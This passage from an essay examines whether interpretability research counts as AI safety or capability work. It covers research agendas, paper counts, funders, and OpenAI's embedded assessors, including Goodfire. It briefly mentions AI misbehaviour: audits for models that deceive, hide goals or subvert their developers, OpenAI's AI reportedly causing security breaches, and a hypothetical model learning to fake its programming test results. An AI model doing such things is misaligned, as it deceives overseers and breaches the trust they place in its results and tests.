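A recent dispute suggests that researchers now worry less about publishing foundational claims than the 2023 criteria would recommend. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published a post arguing that researchers have misread the apparent tangle inside neural networks. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he re-examined a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cars and cats, and found that it was detecting a V shape common to both. If many confusing neurons have such simple explanations, the discovery could help researchers monitor models and perhaps design better ones. Hobbhahn and his co-author had used a breakthrough on this problem as their example of a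 finding that could greatly advance both.

The critics quoted in that article objected to the evidence, not to the decision to publish. Potts called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. He thought the post would give outsiders a false idea of the field's progress.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI, so Altman may have noticed him even without a public post. Altman's interest could also concern safety as much as capability.

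*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the opposite of a closed network, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and new architecture designs, and could run the same experiments. If one side objected to some of the other's research, the two could discuss it and perhaps ban it. A ban would come after everyone had read a dangerous interpretability finding, so the plan works only if governments can stop developers from using it.

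## How labs, funders and surveys divide the work

Most people who draw up research agendas, run laboratories or give out grants put interpretability under safety, often because their scheme has no other category for it.

### Interpretability in research agendas

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues proposed an influential division of the field into four areas. Robustness is the ability to withstand unusual or hostile inputs. Monitoring means spotting hazards, and alignment means reducing hazards that come from the model itself. Systemic safety deals with the setting around a model, for example by using AI to strengthen a hospital's defences against hackers. In later lists of problems, Hendrycks put interpretability under monitoring.

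That suits a probe used to monitor for misuse, but other work less well. Marks and colleagues made a classifier cope better with a new mix of people by removing gender features, which is robustness work. Goodfire changed how a model behaved by using probes as rewards, which is closer to alignment. None of the four areas covers work that makes models more capable. A list of safety problems doesn't need such an area, but readers also can't use the list to judge whether interpretability belongs on it.

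*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) draws on comments by more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It sorts research by the stage at which people use it. Risk assessment estimates how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying, building and verifying a system, and control covers monitoring it afterwards and intervening when necessary.

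By these definitions, interpretability could belong to all three areas. An audit for hidden objectives assesses risk, a search for shortcuts in an unfinished classifier is part of development, and a probe on live traffic is a form of control. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap. For example, they say that how to classify a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons depends on whether the filter counts as part of the system.

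They also limit the agenda to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Because of the word "merely", this rule admits research that adds both power and trustworthiness, in any proportion. Human feedback would qualify, although it turned text predictors into commercial products. The stricter definition in *Safetywashing* requires safety research to be separable from general progress in capabilities, which would exclude some of the same work.

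The rule is generous partly because the agenda is meant to help rivals cooperate. Song and colleagues look for results that competitors would gain from sharing, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. They expect sharing to work best when a result gives little competitive advantage, so an interpretability finding that helps a company design a better model would be a poor candidate. The 2026 edition, by Casper and Mindermann, makes a similar exception for sensitive intellectual property.

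Casper and Mindermann added a fourth area, societal resilience, because recent incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. They also recommend some safety research partly because it will help companies sell more AI. Doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are holding back their adoption, so progress on these problems is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

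### A count of company papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
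| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller subjects, including honesty and unlearning | 11 | 14% |
| Interactions between AI systems, and control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues included papers that met three conditions. First, one of the companies had to have published the paper on its website, or the first author had to list that company as an affiliation. Second, the paper's date had to fall within the period. Third, the paper had to be relevant to "safe AI development", which they define as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, reading further if they were unsure, and then gave each paper the one category that fitted it best.

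The 24% figure is the share of the companies' safety papers that are about interpretability, so it does not measure how much of their interpretability research is about safety. If the companies had also published 21 interpretability papers on designing better architectures or generating text faster, the reviewers would have excluded them as irrelevant to safety, and the result would still have been 19 papers out of 80. Yet more than half of the companies' interpretability papers, 21 of 40, would have been capability research.

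Putting each paper in only one category also affects the counts. If 8 of the 19 interpretability papers also studied whether models are honest, and another reviewer filed them under honesty, interpretability would fall to 11 papers, or 14%, and honesty would rise from 3 to 11.

The count also separates findings from their later uses. Anthropic's 2022 induction-head study meets all three conditions. Hyena, an architecture the study helped to inspire, came from researchers outside the three companies who wanted a substitute for attention that needed less compute, so it fails the first and third conditions. A survey built this way records the study's contribution to safety but not its contribution to capability.

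Delaney and colleagues write in a footnote that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research". They also warn that companies may keep some safety research secret because it would help competitors build more capable models. If so, the missing papers are disproportionately those that serve both safety and capability, and the published record makes the companies' safety research look more purely about safety than it is.

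### Why companies pay for interpretability

To account for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons a company might invest in each subject: its reputation, regulation, and the usefulness of its products.

They expected interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, who rarely notice it, but to help it hire technical experts, who do. Regulation could encourage or discourage investment. If a government forbade driverless cars to take account of who the pedestrians are when planning for a crash, a manufacturer would find it hard to prove compliance without understanding its software, which would give it a reason to invest in interpretability. But a company might also worry that better tools would encourage governments to pass such rules sooner.

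Delaney and colleagues think interpretability could speed up the science of deep learning and so make it easier to design better systems, and they give Hyena as an example. They call the economic benefits indirect but potentially significant. So one of the main reasons they give for companies to do this safety research is that it may advance capabilities. They expected the opposite for some research on power-seeking AI systems, since restricting how a system pursues its goals could make it less valuable.

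However, commercial incentives don't explain the pattern very well. Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers, which is either 71% or 63% of them, because Delaney and colleagues give the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another. They suggest that Anthropic's share may reflect its particular values and history. If usefulness were the main motive, the other two companies would probably have done as much, unless they did the work and didn't publish it.

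The analysis was meant to help other funders avoid paying for work that companies will do anyway. Delaney and colleagues named three subjects that might progress slowly without outside money: interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Interpretability is not among the three, so a donor could conclude that companies will pay for it.

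That would be true of only part of the field. Delaney and colleagues expected companies that work on human feedback to favour methods with quick returns over speculative ones. If they treat interpretability the same way, they will pay for debugging tools and cheap monitors but not for a long search for signs of hidden goals. A donor who wants to add to what companies fund could pay for that search, perhaps at universities. Delaney and colleagues think academics are well placed to do interpretability research because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication.

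### Two communities with the same methods

Researchers also sort interpretability work by who did it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four senses, two describing the research and two describing a community. The table applies the four senses to three imaginary studies.

| Sense of "mechanistic interpretability" | A linguist's probe for grammar | A linguist's experiment that switches off attention heads | A safety researcher's probe for deception |
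|---|---|---|---|
| Finding causal mechanisms inside a model | No | Yes | No |
| Any study of a model's internals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work by the mechanistic community | No | No | Yes |
| Any interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The community sense of the term came about by historical accident. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were studying how neural networks represent grammar. Their first workshop on the subject, BlackBoxNLP, took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. By 2020 they were using probes, studying attention and individual neurons, and sometimes changing a model's internals to test for cause and effect.

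Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around the same time to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, the dominant but increasingly doubted method for interpreting image models. His approach was new for images, but when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they largely continued what others were already doing.

The people who joined them often came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many had come to believe that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers didn't know this second community existed, and some who found out complained that it was reinventing their methods.

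Activation patching shows how confused the labels became. Researchers using this technique copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two teams first applied it to neural networks in 2020. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited it to a later paper on editing facts in language models. He counted the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper that used it. Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and taste.

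So a paper's method reveals little about its purpose. A linguist and a safety researcher may train the same kind of probe, one to learn how a model handles verbs and the other to detect when it lies. Either result could help an engineer. But some safety researchers advised against publishing work that might advance capabilities, while language researchers routinely submitted their findings to conferences.

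The split also helps explain why surveys of interpretability disagree. Mosbach and colleagues started from the two leading language conferences and found that many researchers outside interpretability cite its work and some use it to build better systems. Delaney and colleagues started from three AI companies and a definition of safety, and most of the interpretability papers they found came from Anthropic. The two surveys cover largely different groups of people, and neither describes the whole field.

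Money has since drawn the communities together. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Students also wanted to work on it, and many language researchers began to use the term for their own research. It now often covers the whole field. Some of the rise in "mechanistic" papers is therefore a change of label, so funders can't assume that more people are working on safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe also warn that the money might disappear if safety researchers lose faith in the approach, though they expect many people to carry on out of curiosity.

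### Where laboratories put their teams

The three leading companies have all treated interpretability as safety research in their organisation charts. Anthropic has a separate interpretability team, whose stated mission is to understand how language models work internally as a foundation for safety. At Google DeepMind, Nanda's team belongs to the group responsible for AGI safety and alignment.

OpenAI's arrangements have changed more often. Olah led interpretability research there until he and several colleagues moved to Anthropic. OpenAI's Superalignment team, created to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, later used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024, and Delaney and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such work would continue. OpenAI did continue it, publishing a study of persona features in 2025,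 and now uses probes to monitor its own agents.

A team's place on the org chart shows what the company wants from it, but doesn't determine who uses its results. An engineer training the next model can read the safety team's findings as easily as anyone else in the company, and probably sooner than anyone outside it.

The safety label probably fits interpretability research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind better now that their teams concentrate on immediate safety problems. When the teams aimed to explain whole models, their work could have produced almost any kind of finding, including how to build a better architecture.

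### Goodfire's business

Interpretability is Goodfire's whole business, so the company cannot settle whether its work is safety or capability research by giving one team a safety label. It sells tools for understanding and designing models, and describes its purpose partly in terms of safety. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

Later that year OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least four times as much. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) relays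 the report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted help with a safety problem, but the breaches had also interrupted its training. A company in that position would pay a lot for a tool that could explain such a failure quickly, whether it cared more about preventing another or resuming training, so we can't tell from the price OpenAI considered which mattered more.

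Goodfire's public work appeals to both motives. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models with their data and code, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's post-training system. Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that preserved the broader gains in capability. A commercial customer would ask for roughly the same work. Other researchers can also check the results because Ai2's system is open.

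### Assessor or contractor

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of four outside "embedded assessors". OpenAI said the four organisations would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

OpenAI describes Goodfire's part rather differently in a more detailed account that Mowshowitz quotes. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds.

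The other three have tasks that look more like an inspection:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test claims such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits.
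- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights for both the company and the public.

Mowshowitz concludes Goodfire's arrangement seems a lot like contract work. He is still glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability, and he considers all four organisations good choices.

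Suppose Goodfire found, three weeks into an OpenAI training run, that the model was learning to fake the results of its programming tests. Goodfire would tell the training team, which would correct the reward, and the finished model would cheat less and solve more problems. This would help both safety and capability, and would probably do more good than a report written after the run. But outsiders might never learn how close OpenAI came to releasing a model that cheats. An independent assessor would have to record the problem and judge how serious it was.

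It would also be awkward for Goodfire to help repair a training run and then assess the resulting model, because it would be judging its own work. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues raised a related problem with companies paying outsiders to develop safety tests, much as they pay accountants to audit their books. An outsider who wants more work has a reason to make the tests easy.

OpenAI's account also has some merit. OpenAI has set rules for all four organisations on disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. An outside team that sees a run in progress may also notice problems that nobody could reconstruct later. If Goodfire is free to publish what it finds, including its failures, the public will get at least some of an assessment's benefit.

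Critics of the programme as a whole complain mainly about access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

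These restrictions probably matter less for Goodfire than for the others. Talking to staff helps an assessor find out what a company has overlooked or would rather not mention, but a team that analyses activations mostly needs the model, its training data and enough computing power. OpenAI says it gives assessors resources such as saved copies of models and training data, depending on what each evaluation requires. Goodfire may therefore have all the access it needs for its own task and still be unable to judge how well OpenAI manages risk.

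Goodfire's stated aim in this agreement is to make OpenAI's models safer, so the work is safety research by purpose. Its effects are harder to classify because debugging a training run can also make the finished model more capable. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the company will train models on the signals Goodfire's tools detect, the practice that safety researchers disagree about.

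### What funders want from interpretability

Governments have often paid for interpretability so that people can use AI in more places. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on explainable AI. The agency wanted methods that would let soldiers and analysts understand a system's recommendations and know when to trust them, without making the system perform worse.

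The Trump administration gave a similar reason in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It said that experts often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. The plan therefore recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models.

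This is a safety purpose, because a commander who can predict what a system will do is less likely to cause a disaster with it. But the aim is to use AI for tasks that are now too risky to give it, so the armed forces will hand more dangerous work to machines if the research succeeds. The overall effect on safety depends on how much more reliable the systems become and how much more heavily people rely on them.

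The National Science Foundation has also paid for interpretability as basic science. In 2024 it gave about $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a facility based at Northeastern University that lets academics study the internals of models too large for their own computers. Researchers can use it to look for deception, to find a faster architecture or just to learn how a model does arithmetic.

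Philanthropic funders are more often concerned with catastrophes. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Several of the topics were about the internals of models. The funder's main concern was that advanced AI systems might pursue harmful goals and hide them from the people overseeing them. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, among the charities that have funded mechanistic research.

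One proposal could suit all these funders. Suppose a university team wants to find out why a model that plans routes for rescue vehicles fails on unfamiliar terrain. DARPA might fund the study because a more reliable planner would be useful in the field, and the National Science Foundation might fund it because nobody knows how the model represents a map. A charity might fund it because the same methods could reveal whether a model is planning something its operators would not want.

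If the team's findings also made planning models more capable in general, DARPA would probably be pleased, but the charity might not be. Delaney and colleagues advise funders to ask whether research could cause harm as well as whether it might bring additional benefits, and a more capable planner could count as either.

Labelling also affects the totals people quote when they compare spending on safety and capability. Suppose a government reports $100 million of safety research, including $40 million for interpretability, and half of the interpretability money goes to making models reliable enough for new uses. Someone who counts all the interpretability work as safety will report $100 million, while someone who excludes work aimed at wider use will report $80 million.
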